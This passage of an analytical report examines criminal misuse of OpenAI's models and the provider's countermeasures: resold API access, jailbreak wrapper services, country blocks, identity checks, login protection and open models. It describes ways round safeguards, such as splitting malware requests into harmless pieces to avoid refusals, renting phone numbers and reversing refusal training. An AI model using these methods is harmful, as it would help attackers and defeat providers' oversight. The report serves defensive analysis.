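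Hughes and colleagues also found a group of threads about reselling OpenAI credit, which became more common a few months after ChatGPT's release. Buyers of this credit could use the API without paying OpenAI themselves. A larger market for resold access has since developed, and much of its business is unrelated to crime. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes unofficial services that offer leading companies' models at a discount and without country limits. It attributes part of the demand to researchers and students who cannot afford official access or live where it is unavailable.

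Criminals can also avoid OpenAI by downloading models and running them themselves, and OpenAI cannot block requests sent to those models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found only 32 that involved downloadable models without refusals. Most of the 32 promoted finished services, and the rest explained how to build one.

Lin and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their results do not show what criminals can do with current ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal API resellers. The agency said the weaknesses they exploited were not new, but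 the software found them faster and searched more thoroughly than a person could, and it cost little to run at scale. The 2023 services had failed to exploit two publicly described flaws, but by late 2026 organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which AI agents had exploited known kinds of weakness.

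## OpenAI's records and the safeguards the findings called for

Check Point's three reports described gaps in OpenAI's controls but recommended few fixes, so most of the lessons for a provider are inferences from Check Point's evidence. OpenAI's help pages and the misuse reports it has published since 2024 give some idea of which gaps it has closed.

### Application review and the end of the Davinci models

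The Telegram bot suggests that a provider has to put safeguards on every way of accessing a model, because people who run into restrictions on one will look for another.

On 1 March 2023, three weeks after Check Point's report, OpenAI replaced its review of applications with automated monitoring, which it said had improved. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*, the company also said it had approved the "overwhelming majority" of the applications it reviewed. OpenAI had a commercial motive too. Co-founder Greg Brockman said it wanted to become "super friendly to developers".

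There is a good case for the change, because a reviewer sees an application once, before anyone uses it, and relies largely on the developer's description. A criminal could describe something harmless or skip the review, and the Telegram bot went on sale while the review was still in force. Monitoring covers the requests customers actually send. OpenAI also announced a default retention period of 30 days for API data, so an investigator could normally look back over about a month of requests.

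The review may have been useful despite its high approval rate. It may have deterred people who expected a rejection, and the few applications OpenAI rejected may have been the ones most likely to cause harm. Monitoring only works once somebody has started sending harmful requests, and a seller who loses one account can try to open another. OpenAI gave no figures in its announcement for how much abuse either method had caught. It could have kept the review just for applications that pass on requests from anonymous customers, which would have spared most developers the paperwork.

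Monitoring did not stop the six wrapper services on OpenAI's models that Lin and colleagues tested in September and October 2023.

Retiring old models had a clearer effect. Lin and colleagues report that when OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models on 4 January 2024, the three services that used them stopped working. OpenAI did not have to find the sellers or prove what their customers were doing. But the withdrawal came almost eleven months after Check Point's report, and Lin and colleagues do not suggest that its purpose was to stop abuse. Lawful developers who used the models also had to switch to others.

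Four of the nine services still worked in March 2024. Two were the jailbreak prompts that sellers offered on their own, and another ran on a downloadable model. The only surviving service on GPT-3.5 was the one that had produced code least often in the tests. The other two had disappeared because their websites shut down. Of the sellers' 25 listings, 24 were still up, including those for the services that had lost their models.

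People can also reach OpenAI's models through other companies. The surviving GPT-3.5 service had an account on a public chatbot platform from July 2023 to March 2024, which broke that platform's rules. Lin and colleagues told two platforms about the 198 free malicious chatbots they had found there, and 150 were still available about five months later. A provider that wants to protect every route to its models therefore also has to hold its business customers to some standard, because they can more easily see who is using each chatbot.

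### Country blocks and identity checks in 2026

Check Point's January report showed that a country block is weak when people can rent the phone numbers it relies on. Check Point did not call for stricter identity checks in the report, but OpenAI has since introduced them for some customers.

The block remains in place and applies to both ChatGPT and the API. In June 2026 OpenAI warned that anyone who offers API access outside the supported countries may lose their account, so the rule also covers wrapper services that serve customers in Russia from another country. The December 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* adds that using a payment method from an unsupported country will lead to a block.

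OpenAI also applies the block after registration. Customers who opened their accounts in a supported country may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported one, and they sometimes still see the error after they return home. But someone in Russia who disguises where they are connecting from may get through.

Identity checks require credentials that are harder to rent than a phone number. OpenAI introduced them in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By October 2026, OpenAI required an original government ID from a supported country and, in some cases, a selfie, according to its *API Organization Verification*. Some products also require checks on the business. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder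 for a banned seller to start again under another company name.

A developer who fails the check can still use whatever OpenAI already allowed. The check therefore protects only selected models and features, and a criminal who can make do with an older model may never face it. ChatGPT users do not normally have to show ID, although OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* warns that the company may ask anyone for it and makes no exceptions.

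Criminals can also borrow real people's identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts connected to a fraudulent employment scheme, possibly North Korean, whose operators tried to recruit people willing to lend their identities for employers' background checks. The same method could work against an AI company's identity checks.

Identity checks largely burden people who have done nothing wrong. A person who sends OpenAI a passport and a selfie gives up anonymity on a service that may also hold their questions about their health or employer. Automated checks also make mistakes. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer was locked out after what the thread's title calls a language mismatch in reading a document. The developer learned that support staff could not reset the check or allow another attempt. The October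 page says only that retries or appeals may be available in some cases.

Taken literally, the rule that an ID must come from a supported country excludes a Russian passport even if its owner has moved to Germany. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which may help some emigrants. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user looked for a definite answer about Russian IDs and found only the advice to try. People who still live in Russia have no permitted way to get access, even for innocent purposes.

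It makes sense to ask for ID before giving someone a model that can find and exploit security flaws. But asking for it from everyone who wants help with an email would put hundreds of millions of people's documents at risk of theft, and would do little to stop phishing, which criminals did successfully before ChatGPT.

### Logins and stolen accounts

Check Point's April report pointed to weak protection at login. One tool it described could test up to 200 email and password pairs a minute. A website could easily notice and block that many attempts from one internet address. But if an attacker spread them over 1,000 addresses, each address would make only one attempt every five minutes, which looks like somebody mistyping a password.

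A stricter limit per address could block legitimate users, because a university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one address. Limits on failed attempts per account do not help much either, since credential stuffing may need only one attempt on each account. A provider has to look for patterns across all login attempts, such as a sudden rise in failures, and treat a correct password from an unfamiliar device with suspicion.

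OpenAI now does the second of these. According to a July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?*, someone logging in from a new device or an unusual location may have to enter a code sent by email or approve the login in the ChatGPT app. This can stop an attacker who has the right password. The email code is weaker, because people who reuse their ChatGPT password may well use it for their email too.

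Users can also turn on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. It was still optional in November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)* states that administrators cannot require it across a ChatGPT workspace or an API organisation, so one careless employee can still put an otherwise careful company at risk. Programs that call the API present a key instead of logging in, so a thief who copies the key avoids the login checks.

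Login protection matters more as OpenAI adds identity checks, because a stolen account keeps the approvals its owner obtained. OpenAI may have checked the owner's phone number, card and passport, but it can't use those past checks to identify who is using the account now. If verification unlocks better models, verified accounts also become more attractive to steal.

OpenAI continues some monitoring after login. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists sudden rises in use and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions among the warning signs. The shared "lifetime" subscriptions that Check Point found in 2023 might well have produced both, but so might a family sharing one account. OpenAI also suggests that users who keep running into restrictions turn off any VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address and that many people use for privacy.

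The strongest protection is optional for most people. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* announced a setting that replaces the password with passkeys, which are cryptographic credentials stored on a phone, computer or separate security key. Credential stuffing cannot work on these accounts because they have no password to test. The setting also shortens sessions, which limits how long a thief can use a login token copied by an infostealer, and it stops anyone from recovering the account by email or text message.

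OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* warns that users who lose all their passkeys and recovery keys may permanently lose their account. The protection is not available for accounts that a large company manages for its staff.

OpenAI requires the setting for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security researchers models with fewer restrictions. The requirement began on 1 June 2026 for the most capable models. Yubico (2026) confirmed that since 1 September members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device. Yubico sells such devices and is OpenAI's partner in the scheme.

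These members prove their identity when they apply and then use the physical key whenever they log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check connects a real person to the account, while the key protects the account afterwards. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that the key makes a compromised account much harder to resell. The alliance promotes passkeys, but its argument is sound because a distant buyer could not log in with a copied password. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that physical keys can be awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision and could make access to better models less equal.

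Ordinary accounts, the kind Check Point saw for sale, do not have to meet this standard. Many still rely on a password and an occasional email code.

### What OpenAI's threat reports add

Unlike Check Point, OpenAI can read the requests people send and the answers they get, though it often cannot tell what happened to the output.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because their users had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for those groups. OpenAI does not say where the operator lived, and Russian speakers live in many supported countries, so the case does not prove that anyone got past the country block.

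The model refused direct requests for malicious software. The operator instead asked for individually harmless pieces of code, such as code for handling browser data and uploading files, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A model that judges each request separately has little basis for refusing such requests, as with the PDF script in Check Point's test of the Telegram bot.

The refusals probably still made the work harder. Many of the requests required detailed knowledge of Windows, and the operator had to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together. A beginner who could only ask for finished malware would have got nothing useful. Against a more skilled user, a provider needs to review an account's work across several conversations. OpenAI's investigators could do that here because the operator used a few accounts and kept returning to the same code.

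OpenAI banned the accounts and shared technical details with other companies. It found no evidence that its models had given the operator abilities unavailable from public sources. This is the company's judgement of its own product, and it only concerns whether the help was new. A tool that finds errors in familiar kinds of malware can still save a criminal a lot of time.

These reports only cover misuse that OpenAI caught, so they may miss criminals who left less of a trail, and they don't show what share of malicious users OpenAI finds. A rise in bans could mean more abuse, better detection or both. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI acknowledged that it could see "only a small portion" of the employment scheme's activity.

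The same report describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, that OpenAI banned. Their users were writing sales material and correcting code for a tool to monitor social media. If OpenAI was right about where they were, they had evidently found a way around the country block on ChatGPT. OpenAI could read the code while the users were correcting it, but the code mostly called on a downloadable model from Meta, the owner of Facebook, so OpenAI had no way to know whether anyone ever ran the tool.

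### Resold access and downloadable models

In a November 2026 warning, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named illegal resellers and cheap open models as sources of the AI behind recent attacks. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers broke into others' systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

The resellers sell access much as the Telegram bot did in 2023, but to far more capable models. A provider sees the reseller's account and a mixture of requests from people it has never registered, so an ID check identifies the reseller at most. Closing the account cuts off all the customers at once, but they can move to another reseller. Resellers are also hard to detect because a lawful app with thousands of users produces a similar mixture of requests. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports how many of the attacks used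 resold access, so there is no way to tell how many a provider could have prevented with stricter controls.

Open models are harder to safeguard because their developers publish the trained model itself, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer then has no accounts to verify or ban and no request logs to investigate, and it can't enforce a country block once people can copy the files from one another. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but others can reverse that training. It also can't withdraw every copy the way OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models. The service in Lin and colleagues' study that used a downloadable model was unaffected by that withdrawal and still worked two months later.

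A company that rents out access to an open model can monitor requests and close accounts. Criminals can avoid this by running a smaller or older model themselves. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that the safeguards on older open models "are easy to overcome", and that attackers who meet a refusal can start a new session. He also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

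Routine attacks no longer need the best models. A hacker got through much of an attack with vague requests to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, according to an article in Lawfare, which argues that a model run on the hacker's own computer could now do the same work. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' products, which gives attackers more options "outside of monitored services".

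Providers still control access to their newest models for a while. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones. Strict checks on a new model could give defenders those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have something similar. Organisations would have to use that time, but many have been slow to fix even old problems. The National Cyber Security Centre said that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the automated tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect.
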